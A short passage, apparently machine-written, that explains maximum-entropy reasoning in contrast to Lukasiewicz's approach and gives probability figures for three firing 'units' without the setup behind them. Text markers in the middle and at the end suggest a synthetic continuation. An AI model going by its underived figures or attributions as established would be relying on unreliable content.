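Lukasiewicz contrasts his approach with that of Bacchus and colleagues, which he says is closely related to maximum-entropy reasoning. Maximum-entropy reasoning means choosing the most evenly spread probability distribution that fits the findings. For the three units, this gives 0.125 from the rates alone, 0.25 with the agreement, 0.05 with the pair finding and 0.10 with both. The method includes a presumption of independence wherever the findings allow it, so nobody has to write that presumption as a set of defaults. But a distribution over n units covers 2ⁿ patterns of firing, so computing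 it directly is impractical for a network of realistic size.
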